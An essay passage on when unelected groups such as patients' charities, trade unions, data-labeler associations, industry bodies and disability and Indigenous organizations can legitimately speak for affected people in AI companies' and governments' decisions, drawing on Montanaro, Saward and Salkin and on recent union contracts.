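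So the sociologist can't fully control whether the committee treats the testimony as representation. If the committee's report says that "gig workers told us" something only the sociologist said, it attributes the sociologist's words to them, however careful the testimony was. But if credibility and reliance were enough to make someone a representative, anyone who runs an opinion poll would qualify, which stretches the word too far. It seems better to keep the word for cases where the audience accepts someone's answer in place of the group's own, as the committee would if it canceled its session with couriers because it had already heard from the sociologist.

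## When an unelected representative is legitimate

An audience can make someone a group's representative without asking the group, so having the role doesn't show that the person deserves it. *The Economist* asked "Who elected Oxfam?" about the charity, which presses governments for fairer trade rules on behalf of the world's poor.

In *Who Elected Oxfam?* (2018), the political theorist Laura Montanaro argues that an unelected organization can still represent people democratically. Elections let people choose who acts for them and remove those who do it badly, and Montanaro thinks people can sometimes get similar control by other means.

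One account uses two criteria to judge whether an unelected representative is legitimate. Both concern the affected constituency, the people whose lives a decision changes. Responsiveness is whether the representative pursues what those people want or need. Empowered inclusion is whether they have power over the representative, such as the power to authorize it or hold it accountable for what it says. The criteria distinguish democratic, surrogate, skewed and failed representation.

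### One patients' group, four ways

Suppose a company makes a chatbot that explains medical test results. The company asks for comments on whether the chatbot should tell patients at once when a blood test shows that their kidneys have become much worse, or wait until a doctor has called. A kidney patients' group replies, "Patients want to know straight away."

In the democratic version, the group's staff have spent a month consulting patients in dialysis clinics, including many who aren't members. They published a draft and changed it when patients asked that the result come with a nurse's phone number. Patients also elect the committee that can dismiss the group's director.

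In the surrogate version, nurses run the group. They have read the research, know the clinics well, and are right about what patients want. But most patients have never heard of the group, and those who have can't change what it does. The group serves patients well only because the nurses are careful and well-meaning.

In the skewed version, the group faithfully represents its 2,000 voting members, but few of them are the patients with the most at stake. Most have mild kidney disease, rarely get a frightening result, and want to see every number immediately. Older patients whose kidneys are close to failing seldom join, and many of them would rather hear bad news from a doctor.

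In the failed version, the director wrote the reply in an evening, hoping for a seat on the company's advisory board. The director never asked patients what they wanted and got their wishes wrong, and the patients cannot remove the director.

The company receives the same sentence every time, so it can't tell the versions apart without asking how the group arrived at its view and who could have stopped it. The answer also affects how the company can use the sentence. The nurses' reply may be better evidence of what patients need than the elected committee's, but the company can't honestly report it as patients' agreement to the rule.

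A group can also be more than one type of representative at once. The elected committee might represent dialysis patients democratically, but it could act only as a surrogate for people with undiagnosed kidney disease.

### Holding an advocate to account

Montanaro discusses eight ways to hold an unelected representative accountable. In the patients' case they would work roughly as follows.

| Mechanism | What happens to the patients' group | Who can use it |
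|---|---|---|
| Voice | Patients complain to it or criticize it publicly | Any patient who knows what it said |
| Organizational exit | Members leave | Members only |
| Discursive exit | Patients declare that it doesn't speak for them | Any patient who knows what it said |
| Public reputation | Newspapers report that it never asked patients | Mainly journalists, though patients can tip them off |
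| Peers | Other health charities stop signing letters with it | Other organizations |
| Hierarchy | Its board dismisses the director | The board |
| Funders | A foundation ends its grant | Donors |
| Law | A regulator or court penalizes it for breaking the law | Regulators, and anyone with a right to sue |

Patients can use voice and discursive exit directly, but only if they find out about the claim. Patients who never joined the organization cannot use organizational exit. Patients may be able to prompt a news story or a legal case, but someone else decides the outcome. They have no part in sanctions imposed by peers or funders, and they have a part in the board's sanctions only if they elect the board.

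The mechanisms also differ in strength. The group could close within months if it lost its main grant, while a patient's angry post might have no effect. So a group could be subject to all eight mechanisms and still answer mostly to its donors. A foundation could reduce this problem by asking patients what they think of the group before renewing its grant. The company could also help by publishing each submission under the name of the organization that sent it.

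Saward (2016), in *Fragments of equality in representative politics*, offers a different test. A representative claim is democratically legitimate to the extent that the appropriate constituency continues to accept it while free to reject it. Saward deliberately sets no separate standard for a good representative, because in a democracy that judgment belongs to the people represented. Under this test, patients could make the nurses' group legitimate by freely accepting it, even if it had never given them a vote.

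The conditions under which patients accept a group as their representative matter as much as the acceptance itself. If patients hear many competing claims and can easily object, low support for the group is strong evidence against it. High support is weaker evidence for the group if it is the only one they have ever heard of. Silence is very weak evidence, and Salkin (2021) warns in *Democracy within, justice without* that a marginalized group may fail to object precisely because its members are used to being ignored.

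Sometimes nobody can find out what a group accepts, for example because a dictatorship punishes people for speaking. Saward suggests that we should then favor advocates who are working to create the conditions for a free answer. One example is Ken Saro-Wiwa, the Nigerian writer who campaigned for the rights of marginalized groups and died for it. Relying on such advocates is a reasonable second best for people living under a dictatorship, but it would be hard to justify for a chatbot company, which could ask some of its users what they accept.

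### What the representative owes the group

Salkin approaches the question from the representative's side, focusing on people who speak for oppressed or marginalized groups. These groups often have nobody else to speak for them. They can't easily correct a spokesperson who misrepresents them, and they can't vote that person out, which leaves them vulnerable to someone who is supposed to help them. Salkin thinks speaking for them is permissible only if the representative fulfills two sets of duties.

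The duties of "democracy within" concern how representatives treat the group. They should consult its members, explain what they themselves are doing and why, and welcome criticism. In the 2021 article, the fourth duty is to make the group less reliant on any one person, for example by training possible rivals. In Salkin's later book, the fourth is tolerating dissent.

Representatives only have to make their best efforts to consult the group, since nobody can poll a majority of a group whose size is unknown. If the members are out of reach, as prisoners may be, the representative can ask people close to them, such as relatives or lawyers. The harder it is to consult people beforehand, the more the representative must do to let them complain afterwards. This matters when AI companies discuss unreleased products with delegates in confidence. If a delegate representing patients can't tell them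 about a meeting until the product comes out, the delegate should at least tell them then. A delegate who has promised never to tell them can't fulfill the duty to let them complain.

The duties of "justice without" require the representative to use their influence with people outside the group against the injustice it faces. What this involves depends on the case. If few people know that a group exists, the representative should usually start by making it known. But someone who speaks for homeless people may have good reason not to tell the police where they are sleeping. Salkin argues that a women's advocate may have decisive reason to refuse an invitation to address a male supremacist association, even if she could persuade it to stop defending rape, because accepting might express an objectionable regard for the association.

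The two sets of duties can conflict. The mayor of Montgomery asked for the bus boycott's spokesman at a closed meeting. That meeting produced no agreement, but Salkin asks us to imagine that the city had offered King a good deal and wanted an answer on the spot. King would have lost the offer if he had taken it back to the riders, so he could have accepted it only by deciding for them.

Salkin would generally have King take a deal back to the riders, because people who are already at the mercy of others have a strong claim to be treated as equals by their own defenders. She allows exceptions if the group has authorized the representative, if it has other ways of being heard, or, rarely, if its need is desperate. If accepting a deal would save people from violence, the representative may accept it but must then promptly ask the group to ratify it.

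Few consultations about AI are emergencies of this kind. A company's launch date may be urgent for the company, but a patients' delegate should still ask patients first.

### Making concessions

Delegates often bargain as well as advise. Suppose the company says that doctors object to instant results and asks whether the patients' group would accept a 48-hour delay. The delegate agrees in return for a phone line staffed by nurses. The company writes the delay into its rules and records that patients accepted it.

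On Salkin's view, the delegate needs authorization from patients to do this, just as the sociologist needed it from the couriers. An authorized delegate may be able to make commitments for patients, and in some cases can fairly criticize those who don't keep them. Otherwise, the delegate has committed at most their own organization, and patients who later demand instant results aren't breaking any agreement.

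Even an unauthorized concession has practical effects. In 1895, the Black educator Booker T. Washington told a mixed audience at an exposition in Atlanta that agitating for social equality was "the extremest folly". W. E. B. Du Bois later complained that white opinion was only too willing to answer, "If that is all you and your race ask, take it." Salkin compares this to anchoring in negotiations, where an early offer makes it hard to get more later. Patients who want instant results would now have to argue against the company, the doctors and a concession already made in their name.

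Groups can authorize a representative without a formal vote, as Black bus riders did in the Montgomery boycott. There were about 40,000 of them, too many to ask one by one, so the organizers called a meeting of community leaders. Between 40 and 70 came, and the 20 or so who stayed to the end backed a boycott. The organizers didn't learn whether the riders agreed until Monday morning. They had hoped 60% would take part, but when King drove around the city checking the buses, nearly all the riders had stayed off. That evening, three to four thousand people who couldn't fit into the church for the organizers' meeting stood outside and listened over loudspeakers.

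Salkin says this is far more support than anyone should require. A patients' delegate could do something more modest, such as asking patients beforehand which compromises they would accept. If the company proposes a compromise that nobody foresaw, the delegate can answer, "We'd recommend that, but we can't agree to it for patients until we've asked them."

### Do the arguments for unelected voices hold up?

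Defenders of unelected advocates can argue that elections leave gaps, that competition keeps advocates honest, and that their voices make politics more equal.

Salkin points out that undocumented immigrants can't vote, and that elected politicians avoid some people who badly need representation. In parts of the United States, the law bars registered sex offenders from living near schools, parks and day-care centers, which can leave them with almost nowhere to live. Few legislators will raise this because voters would punish them, so campaign groups such as Texas Voices for Reason and Justice do.

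But a gap is only a reason for someone to speak, not for any particular group to do so. Unlike undocumented immigrants, most kidney patients can vote, and few politicians are afraid to be seen helping them. The best argument for the patients' group is that elections are never decided by a chatbot's rules. Saward argues more generally that unelected advocates can take up narrow, short-lived or cross-border issues more easily than politicians can. This is true, but it is an equally good argument for the chatbot makers' trade association.

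Competition among informal representatives should help in principle. Salkin thinks that having several of them encourages argument between them and brings out differences within the group. After the Me Too movement began, the number of people who described being assaulted or harassed showed how common assault and harassment were better than a few official spokespeople could have.

Competition disciplines advocates only if the affected people choose between them. Caterers compete for a school's contract, but the children who eat the lunches don't award it. Patients' groups likewise compete for grants, press coverage and invitations, and can win all three without patients ever learning what they said.

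Kuyper argues in *Systemic Representation* that the standards we apply to unelected representatives should depend on their position in the wider democratic system. On this approach, a patients' group that writes newspaper articles could be legitimate with fairly weak internal checks, because readers can object. A group that negotiates with a company in private would need much stronger checks, since nobody outside the room can object to what it says there.

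The claim about equality is the weakest. Every adult citizen has one vote, but people with time, education and good contacts can also have an organization to represent them. Saward accepts that advocates can't draw attention to all inequalities equally, partly because education affects people's confidence and their access to the media. The bias can exist inside a movement too. Salkin recounts that the organizer Ella Baker criticized a leading civil rights organization for caring about the ballot and public accommodations while ignoring sharecroppers who could barely afford a bus fare.

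Removing the advocates wouldn't make things equal, however. The company would still hear from its investors and lawyers, and patients would have less influence than before. The effect of adding a group depends on whom it represents. A group that speaks for people on dialysis who don't read English would probably narrow the gap, while another group of well-connected patients would probably widen it.

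One proposal that Saward discusses would give every citizen equal vouchers to spend on the advocacy groups they support. This would help groups whose supporters are poor. Saward is wary of making advocacy official, though, because people often trust advocates for being independent of the state. According to research Saward cites, a series of elected national bodies for Aboriginal people in Australia failed because the government had created and funded them and they were not closely enough connected to Aboriginal communities. Vouchers seem less exposed to this problem because citizens would choose which groups to fund, but vouchers would not help people who have no group to support.

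### Watchdogs, companies and the right to decide

Delegates need a stronger mandate to decide something than to argue for it. Erman and Furendal separate these roles in *The Democratization of Global AI Governance and the Role of Tech Companies*. Democratic agents decide on laws and policies on behalf of others who have authorized them. The authorization can be direct, as when citizens elect the European Parliament, or indirect, as when elected governments appoint the members of the European Commission. Agents of democracy have no such authority, but they strengthen democratic values such as transparency, accountability and inclusion.

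AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that examines how companies and governments use automated decisions, is arguably already an agent of democracy. It doesn't need a mandate to publish an investigation or tell a regulator that a system violates human rights, but it would need one to decide which systems are legal.

States could give an unelected representative a mandate, as the Geneva Conventions do for the International Committee of the Red Cross, which monitors how international humanitarian law is implemented. Erman and Furendal think some AI watchdogs might eventually get authority in a similar way. They consider this much less likely for AI companies, whose influence comes from technical knowledge and market power. States have usually delegated to groups with moral authority, which civil-society groups get from promoting goals that people generally see as good.

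When governments invite AI companies to help write regulation, the companies represent only themselves. Erman and Furendal argue that this remains true even if a company faithfully passes on its users' concerns, because the users never authorized it to. A company that publishes its models' rules and answers criticism could be an agent of democracy, provided it isn't just trying to look good to customers, but its openness gives it no right to decide for anyone else.

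This is awkward for companies that want to share power. If the chatbot company gives the patients' group a binding vote on the 48-hour delay, that limits what the company can do and may well protect patients. But the vote alone doesn't make the group a democratic agent, because the company has no authority from patients to pass on. The group would have to get that authority from the patients themselves, or from a government that answers to them.

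## Trade unions and industry associations as voices of their members

A trade union gets authority from its members as part of its ordinary work. Workers join, pay dues, elect the leaders, often vote on the agreements the union signs, and can leave. A patients' group can't easily get similar authority, because most patients have never heard of it. So when a union speaks for its members about their jobs, it has the strongest formal claim to represent people of any outside group in an AI value process. That claim is weaker when the union speaks for workers in general, or about something other than work.

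### How a US union gets its mandate

In the United States, the minimum rules come from the Labor-Management Reporting and Disclosure Act, which Congress passed in 1959 after public outcry over union corruption. According to a U.S. Department of Labor guide for unions, members of a local union must elect its officers directly, by secret ballot, at least every three years. A national union must hold elections at least every five years, either by a secret ballot of all members or at a convention of delegates whom members elected by secret ballot.

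A union can't get around this by making nearly everyone ineligible for office. One Steelworkers local required candidates to have attended half its meetings for three years, which excluded 96.5% of the members. The Supreme Court rejected the rule in 1977.

Suppose an AI company asks a call-center workers' union whether the company's voice agent should always offer callers the option of speaking to a human. The person who answers is probably a policy officer, who doesn't have to be elected if they only carry out policy set by the union's elected leaders. The members give the leaders their mandate, and the leaders pass it to the officer. The company can check that mandate by asking whether the elected board approved the answer.

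Members of many unions also vote on whether to ratify a labor contract, though federal law doesn't require this. The Association for Union Democracy's *Constitutions and By-laws* explains that the right comes from the union's constitution, which courts enforce as a contract between the union and its members. However, an appeals court held in *American Postal Workers Union v. American Postal Workers Union* (OpenJurist) that a union can't let some members ratify their contracts and refuse the same right to others.

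A union vote can meet the legal standard and still be a poor measure of what members want. Smoger (2023), in *Protecting Democracy Within Unions*, describes a 2018 contract at Cub Foods, a Minnesota grocery chain, under which some workers would lose a special pension. According to a member who sued, the union left the change out of the materials it gave voters, and its staff moved people who had asked about the pension into a separate room. The court dismissed the case because it read the act as forbidding only discrimination between members, which the member hadn't alleged. Other courts have read the act as protecting a "meaningful vote", and Smoger argues that all courts should.

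### What Hollywood's writers and actors won

The best-known union agreements on AI are in film and television. The Writers Guild of America (WGA) won its first AI rules in 2023 after a 148-day strike. WGA's *Artificial Intelligence* lists them. AI doesn't count as a writer, so a studio can't hand someone an AI-generated screenplay and pay only the lower fee for a rewrite. Studios must tell writers when material they provide is AI-generated. They can't require writers to use AI, but writers may use it if the studio agrees.

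The 2026 contract keeps these rules and adds one about training. According to the WGA's summary, a studio that licenses writers' work to train a commercial generative AI system has to notify the guild in writing. The guild can then ask to discuss the license, including any pay for writers, but the studio doesn't have to agree to anything.

The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, also won its first AI protections in 2023. Under the current rules, a studio needs a performer's consent to use a digital replica, an AI copy of the performer's voice or likeness, and must pay for it. The 2026 contract deals with synthetic performers, which AI generates without copying anyone in particular. According to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval*, producers must show that a synthetic performer would add "significant additional value" compared with both a human actor and a digital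 replica. The contract doesn't define the phrase, but the union can take a dispute to an arbitrator and seek damages.

The actors also protected their leverage in future negotiations. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Reveals Details of 4-Year Agreement With Studios, Including Merged Pension Plan* reports that the agreement bars studios from using a digital replica to replace a performer during a strike.

These clauses are stronger than anything outside groups have won by commenting on an AI company's model rules, because someone other than the company can enforce them. But they bind only the studios, so the unions try to influence AI developers with much the same methods as charities. The western branch of the WGA, for example, answered the European AI Office's 2024 consultation on general-purpose models. In October 2026 it joined SAG-AFTRA and other unions in a legal brief supporting *The New York Times*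 in its copyright case against Microsoft and OpenAI.

### How many members said yes

Unions usually announce the percentage of voters who approved a contract. Multiplying that percentage by the turnout gives the share of all eligible members who approved it. In the vote on the 2026 actors' contract, 91.42% of voters approved and turnout was 19.25%, so 17.6% of eligible members approved it.

| Vote | Yes, of votes cast | Turnout | Yes, of all members |
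|---|---|---|---|
| Actors, 2023 | 78.3% | 38.2% | 29.9% |
| Actors, 2026 | 91.4% | 19.3% | 17.6% |
| Writers, 2023 | 98.9% | 8,525 votes | Roughly three quarters |
| Writers, 2026 | 90.4% | At most 43% | At most 39% |
| Directors, 2023 | 87% | 41% | 36% |

The actors' figures for 2023 come from SAG-AFTRA, and the writers' count for that year comes from TheWrap's *Writers Guild Members Ratify Contract With Overwhelming 99% Majority, Ending Strike*. The writers' 2026 percentages are based on a vote of 4,282 to 456 (WGA 2026) and a membership of more than 11,000 (Screen Daily). The 2023 estimate assumes that the guild was about the same size then. The Directors Guild published its turnout in 2023 (DGA 2023), but in 2026 its leaders gave no numbers, saying only that members had voted "overwhelmingly" in favor (DGA 2026).

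The approval rate among actors who voted rose between 2023 and 2026, while the share of all members who voted yes fell by more than a third. This doesn't show that the 2026 contract was less popular, because "no" votes also fell, from about 8% of eligible members to under 2%. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers* (2026) reports that people widely expected the contract to pass and that a strike never seemed likely. Members had three weeks to vote, so their silence is better evidence of acceptance than the silence of patients who never heard what a charity said about them, but it is still only evidence that they could tolerate the deal.

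The votes are much weaker evidence of what members think about AI, because members vote on the whole contract. In 2026 the writers' main problem was their health plan, which had lost $122 million over two years. The new contract promised the plan $321 million, according to TheWrap's *WGA Members Overwhelmingly Vote to Ratify New Studio Deal With 90.4% Approval* (2026). A writer who thought the AI clause was useless but needed health insurance had good reason to vote yes. Union leaders also campaign for the deals they negotiate. SAG-AFTRA (2023) told members in its ballot booklet that the national board recommended a "YES" vote.

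The guild would therefore have to ask writers separately before it could say what they think about AI. It has done some of this. The western branch has a committee that follows members' experiences with AI, and in 2023 more than 400 members used the guild's form to comment to the US Copyright Office. They made up about 4% of the membership and were probably the members who cared most.

### Workers outside the union

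Union leaders often tell governments what "workers" want, but most workers aren't members. In the United States, 10.0% of wage and salary workers belonged to a union in 2025, down from 20.1% in 1983, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Union Members Summary* (2026). In the private sector the figure was 5.9%. Across the mostly rich countries of the OECD, membership halved from 30% of employees in 1985 to 15%, according to the OECD's *Membership of unions and employers' organisations, and bargaining coverage*. Membership ranges from 4.7% in Colombia to 90% in Iceland, so a union leader's claim to speak for workers can deserve much more weight in one country than in another.

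According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Union membership rate 10.0 percent in 2025* (2026), the American rate also excludes the self-employed. This matters for AI because many illustrators, translators and couriers work for themselves.

In 2025, union contracts covered 1.8 million American workers who reported no union affiliation. The 1959 act gives voting rights only to members, so these workers can be subject to AI rules that they had no right to vote on. Under the all-subjected principle, they would have a claim to a say in them.

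Members and non-members may also want different things. In their agreement with SAG-AFTRA, the studios say they will "overwhelmingly" use union actors, which doesn't help non-union actors who compete for the same parts. Sometimes a union has to bargain over AI as an employer. When writers ratified their 2026 contract, employees of the guild's western branch had been on strike for two months, partly over AI protections for themselves.

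The call-center union's members may want a rule that every caller can reach a human, and the union can say so with authority. It doesn't have the same authority to say what callers want, because callers didn't join the union and its members would benefit from the rule even if callers found it a nuisance. The company should treat what the union says about callers as expert testimony from people who talk to them all day, and ask the callers too.

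### The people who train the models

AI companies depend on data labelers, who sort and annotate the material that AI models learn from, and content moderators, who review disturbing posts and images. These workers often work for contractors in poorer countries, and until recently few had an organization to speak for them.

Workers at Sama, a contractor in Nairobi, started the African Content Moderators Union in 2023, according to Mathenge's *Data Workers Organizing*. Late that year, ten Kenyan data workers formed a separate group. They wanted to start a trade union but found this difficult in Kenya, so they founded the Data Labelers Association instead in early 2025, according to Arets's *Data Labelers Association speaks up for invisible workers*. They paid for everything themselves at first, and the association had 800 members within a few months.

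WageIndicator's *Life After Meta* (2026) reports that the association had 1,100 members by June 2026 and quotes its vice president as saying it had met and trained around 30,000 workers in six months. Even if the second figure is only roughly right, the members are a small fraction of the people they speak for. But the founders did the work themselves and seem as well placed as anyone to describe it.

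Most members keep their membership secret because they fear that the platforms will punish them. This makes the association's mandate harder to check. A company that doubts the association's numbers can't ask for the membership list, and an unhappy member can't criticize the leaders openly without revealing that they belong. Workers can, however, easily leave or decline to join. It would be unfair for an AI company to discount the association for its secrecy if workers are hiding from that company's own contractors.

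Lack of leverage is an even bigger problem. 404 Media's *'AI Is African Intelligence'* describes a recruiting event where a speaker told data labelers, "Stakeholders, we can say, but we are at the bottom of the bottom." More than 1,000 Kenyan workers lost their jobs after Meta ended its contract with Sama. The association's gains so far have come mostly from persuasion. It is drafting a code of conduct with Kenyan ministries, and one contractor, CloudFactory, has begun offering three- and six-month contracts on new projects.

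International alliances may help, because a company can move work out of Nairobi more easily than it can avoid workers organised in many countries. In April 2025, workers from nine countries launched a global alliance of content moderators' unions (UNI Global Union, *Content moderators launch first-ever global alliance*, 2025). Two months later, the alliance called on TikTok, Meta, Alphabet and OpenAI to protect moderators' mental health throughout their supply chains (UNI Global Union, *Global content moderators alliance demands Mental Health Protocols in Tech supply chain*, 2025). Dachwitz's *Datenarbeiter:innen hinter KI vereinen ihre Kräfte* (2 December 2026) reports on another initiative, Data Workers United, which aims to connect data workers worldwide.

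These groups mostly make demands about pay, contracts and health, where their mandate is clearest. If OpenAI asked the moderators' alliance which images its models should refuse to make, the answer would be valuable because moderators have seen what people do with such images, but it would be the members' position only if someone had asked them.

### Unions that partner with AI companies

Some unions have chosen to work with AI companies rather than bargain against them. In 2023 the AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American unions, announced a partnership with Microsoft, partly to bring workers' views to the people developing its AI. In 2025 the American Federation of Teachers announced an academy to train teachers to use AI, with funding from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic.

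The argument for such deals is that they give a union early influence. The union may hear about a product before the developers have settled its purpose or built a prototype. Training also makes teachers better critics. A teacher who has marked fifty essays with an AI tutor can tell the company which kinds of good essay the tutor marks too low. The companies would probably train teachers anyway, and without the union the lessons might contain more advertising and fewer warnings.

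The argument against such partnerships is that partners become reluctant to criticize. Suppose a school authority asks a teachers' union whether to buy an AI tutor from a company that pays for the union's academy. The union's answer may be frank, but neither the authority nor the teachers can tell. The union's staff know that the company can decline to renew the grant, and some of their jobs may depend on that money. The company can also mention the union in its publicity, whether or not most teachers like the product.

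Members also have less control over partnerships than over contracts, because a partnership isn't a collective agreement and their right to ratify contracts doesn't cover it. The federal rules for union elections don't apply to federations such as the AFL-CIO, so only the federation's constitution governs how it chooses its leaders. The rules also exempt locals made up entirely of state or local government employees, as many teachers' locals are, except when those locals help elect the officers of a national union that the rules cover.

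SAG-AFTRA, an AFL-CIO affiliate, joined the October 2026 brief against Microsoft, the federation's partner. This is some evidence that affiliates remain free to oppose the partner, but not that the federation's own staff are. The AFT's arrangement seems riskier because it pays for one of the union's own programs. The union could reduce the risk by publishing the agreement, letting members vote on renewing it, and leaving decisions about a funder's products to people whose jobs don't depend on that program.

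### Industry associations

Industry associations are formally structured like unions, with member firms that join, pay dues, choose a board and can usually leave. The Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers, which bargains for the Hollywood studios, has about as clear a mandate as the unions it bargains with, because the studios have to keep the agreements it signs. Most associations outside Europe don't bargain over contracts, according to the OECD, and mainly lobby. Their members can let the association make an argument without committing themselves to anything. Even in Germany, some firms join employers' associations on terms that exempt them from the collective agreements.

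About 55% of private-sector employees in OECD countries work for a firm that belongs to an employers' organization, but only the firm's management gets a vote in it. The figure for Austria is 100% because affiliation is compulsory, so membership there doesn't show that a firm supports the organization.

Industry associations differ from unions most in how members share power. The voting rules in the US Labor-Management Reporting and Disclosure Act of 1959 apply only to unions, so associations can set their own in their bylaws. Many associations scale dues to a firm's revenue, and some reserve board seats for the members that pay most.

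Suppose an association's members are five large AI developers, which each pay $1 million a year, and 300 start-ups, which each pay $5,000. The large firms then provide $5 million of the $6.5 million budget. If votes follow dues, they hold 77% of the votes. If each firm has one vote, they hold less than 2%, but they can still threaten to leave. Losing one large firm would cost the association as much as losing 200 start-ups, so the director would find that threat hard to ignore under either voting rule.

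Start-ups make up 98% of this association's members, but whether it can speak for them depends on the issue. If all 305 firms want a simpler form for reporting safety incidents, it doesn't matter who holds the votes. But suppose a government proposes requiring large developers to disclose known faults to the firms that build on their models. A start-up that sells a voice agent to call centers would want this information, because its own customers will blame it for the faults. The large developers might prefer not to provide it. If the association opposes the rule "on behalf of start-ups", officials should ask how the start-ups voted, which the association can't know unless it has counted their votes separately.

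Associations also claim to speak for "innovation", which isn't a constituency because it has no members who could authorize anyone or complain. "This rule will slow innovation" is a prediction, and officials can judge it like anyone else's, by asking which products the rule would delay, for how long, and what evidence exists from similar rules elsewhere. The association's 305 members don't make the prediction more credible unless they have supplied some of that evidence.

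## Organizations run by affected people and organizations acting for them

Call-center workers elect their union's leaders, so the people who control what the union says about voice agents also have to work alongside those agents. Many charities aren't controlled by the people they serve. A charity for blind people, for example, might have sighted managers, trustees and donors. If an AI company asks it how a chatbot should describe photographs, blind people may have no power over the answer.

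Disabled activists have long campaigned under the motto "nothing about us without us". A UN treaty, the Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, now requires governments to consult disabled people closely, through their representative organizations, on decisions that concern them.

### "Of" and "for"

In *General comment No. 7* (2018), the UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which monitors the treaty, explained which organizations count as representative. An organization "of" disabled people must be "led, directed and governed" by them, and they must make up a clear majority of its members. It should also be independent of public authorities. An organization "for" disabled people provides services to them or advocates on their behalf. The distinction depends on who controls the organization, not on its intentions or expertise, so the kidney patients' group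 that nurses ran would be an organization "for" patients, even though the nurses were right about what patients wanted.

The committee's main worry about organizations "for" disabled people is that they may put their own purposes ahead of disabled people's rights. For example, a government might ask a charity that runs care homes whether AI cameras should watch residents at night. The charity might have good reasons to recommend the cameras, but it would also save money by employing fewer night staff, while the residents would have to live with the cameras.

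Governments should therefore give priority to the views of organizations "of" disabled people on issues that directly concern them. Officials should also tell these organizations how their views were considered, and why. Officials who think a measure needs no consultation must prove that it wouldn't affect disabled people disproportionately. Other civil-society groups can help monitor the treaty, but the committee says they can't stand in for disabled people's own organizations.

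These duties apply to governments, not AI companies, but a company could use the same test. Finding out who sits on an organization's board and what share of its members are disabled is much easier than finding out whom disabled people in general would authorize to speak for them. But passing the test shows less than authorization would, as the committee recognizes. It says that umbrella bodies, which are coalitions of disability organizations, speak only for their member organizations, and only on matters those members have decided together.

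### When an outsider may be the better spokesperson

Salkin discusses three common arguments for choosing representatives from within a group: they understand the group better, audiences find them more credible, and the group trusts them more. A blind user knows that an AI's confident wrong guess about a medicine label is worse than no answer, because she can't check it. A product team may take this more seriously from her than from a sighted adviser. Other blind people may admit to her that they let a chatbot fill in their benefit forms, which they might hide from a charity that also helps assess their claims.

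These advantages have limits. A person doesn't learn what deaf users need from being blind. Salkin adds that insisting on members of the affected group can overburden the few who are available and make everyone else complacent. For example, a product team might decide that accessibility is the blind adviser's job and stop thinking about it.

Salkin describes five situations in which a group needs a spokesperson, but a member is unavailable or would be a bad choice. Each gives a reason, though not always a decisive one, to accept or even prefer an outsider.

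| Situation | AI example | Possible outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted access: the forum excludes members | Only citizens with security clearance can review a system that screens asylum claims | A refugee lawyer with clearance |
| Burden: the role would be too hard on members | A company wants someone to read hundreds of chatbot replies to people who have just been raped | A crisis-line counselor |
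| Discounting: the audience would probably believe a member less | Engineers may dismiss a man with schizophrenia who says a chatbot fed his delusions | A psychiatrist who has treated similar patients |
| Explicit request: members ask for an outsider | A deaf association wants help arguing against an AI sign-language interpreter in a standards committee | A hearing linguist |
| Risk of exposure: speaking would reveal membership and put members in danger | A company asks whether its chatbot should guess users' sexual orientation in countries that criminalize gay sex | A human-rights group based abroad |

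The linguist has the best claim because the association authorized her. The human-rights group could get nearly as good a claim by delivering a statement that gay people in those countries had written anonymously.

Restricted access and discounting are different because the organizer or the audience causes them. A government that excludes refugees shouldn't get much credit for hearing their lawyer. The psychiatrist may persuade the engineers, but they will have learned nothing about listening to patients. Sending both the psychiatrist and the patient, and letting the patient speak first, would probably be better.

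Salkin also thinks that outsiders should sometimes defer to the group even on matters where the outsiders are the experts. If oppressors justified their treatment of a group by claiming that its members couldn't govern themselves, there is a strong presumption against an outsider speaking for the group without deferring to it. This presumption can be overridden only if the group has authorized the outsider and the outsider is actively in conversation with its members. Governments have made this claim about both disabled people and Indigenous peoples, so the presumption should apply to any outsider who speaks for them about AI.

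### What disability organizations asked for

CERMI, a Spanish umbrella body for disability organizations, has a seat on the Advisory Forum that the EU set up under its AI Act. In August 2026 it responded to the European AI Office's consultation on which systems to class as high-risk, according to Discapnet's *El CERMI presenta su contribución a la consulta de la Unión Europea* (2026). CERMI wanted to keep assistive technology, such as software that speaks for someone, from escaping the Act's safeguards because of how a company markets it. It also wanted officials to treat accessibility as a condition for exercising rights, not as an extra feature.

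Discapnet's *El CERMI pide a la Unión Europea una inteligencia artificial accesible* (2026) reports that, at the forum's meeting on 16 November, CERMI asked for disabled people to have accessible tools for controlling what an AI agent does in their name. CERMI also objected to AI companions that simulate feelings to prolong a conversation or charge users to continue an emotional relationship.

Many campaigners would share CERMI's concern about manipulative AI companions, but CERMI added that safeguards must change the product's design without restricting disabled people's access to it or their legal capacity, the right to make their own decisions. Someone who thinks of disabled people mainly as vulnerable might propose keeping them away from companions altogether. CERMI's members have good reason to notice this risk, since the law has often made decisions for disabled people in the name of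 protecting them.

Both reports are CERMI's own accounts, so they are good evidence of what it asked for but not of what it achieved.

### What Indigenous organizations asked for

The Assembly of First Nations, the national advocacy organization for First Nations chiefs in Canada, promotes the interests of more than 600 First Nations. In a brief to Parliament, it explains that it takes direction from resolutions of the assembled chiefs. Its staff can therefore cite a vote by the chiefs when they speak about AI.

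One such resolution is the Assembly of First Nations' *Support for a First Nations Approach to Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It notes that the Assembly has no seat on a federal AI council, and that the Council of Europe's AI convention, which Canada signed in February 2025, doesn't consider Indigenous rights. The chiefs told the Assembly to develop its own strategy on AI and First Nations data by December 2026.

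Canada was consulting the public on a national AI strategy around the same time, so these demands can be compared with those of general digital-rights groups. OpenMedia's *Canada's Consultation for AI Strategy Sidelines Public Interest* drew on 3,020 responses to a survey of its community and called for rights, privacy, sustainability and public accountability. CIPPIC, a legal clinic that works on internet policy, complained that the finished strategy lacked enforceable rights, privacy protection and remedies for harm.

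Digital-rights groups mostly want the government to protect individuals, while the Assembly of First Nations wants First Nations to decide for themselves. In a 2025 statement, the Assembly called for governments to follow the principles of ownership, control, access and possession, under which First Nations govern information about themselves. Privacy law protects a medical record because it identifies a patient. But it may not protect a recording of an elder's story that identifies nobody, even if the community doesn't want a company to train AI on it.

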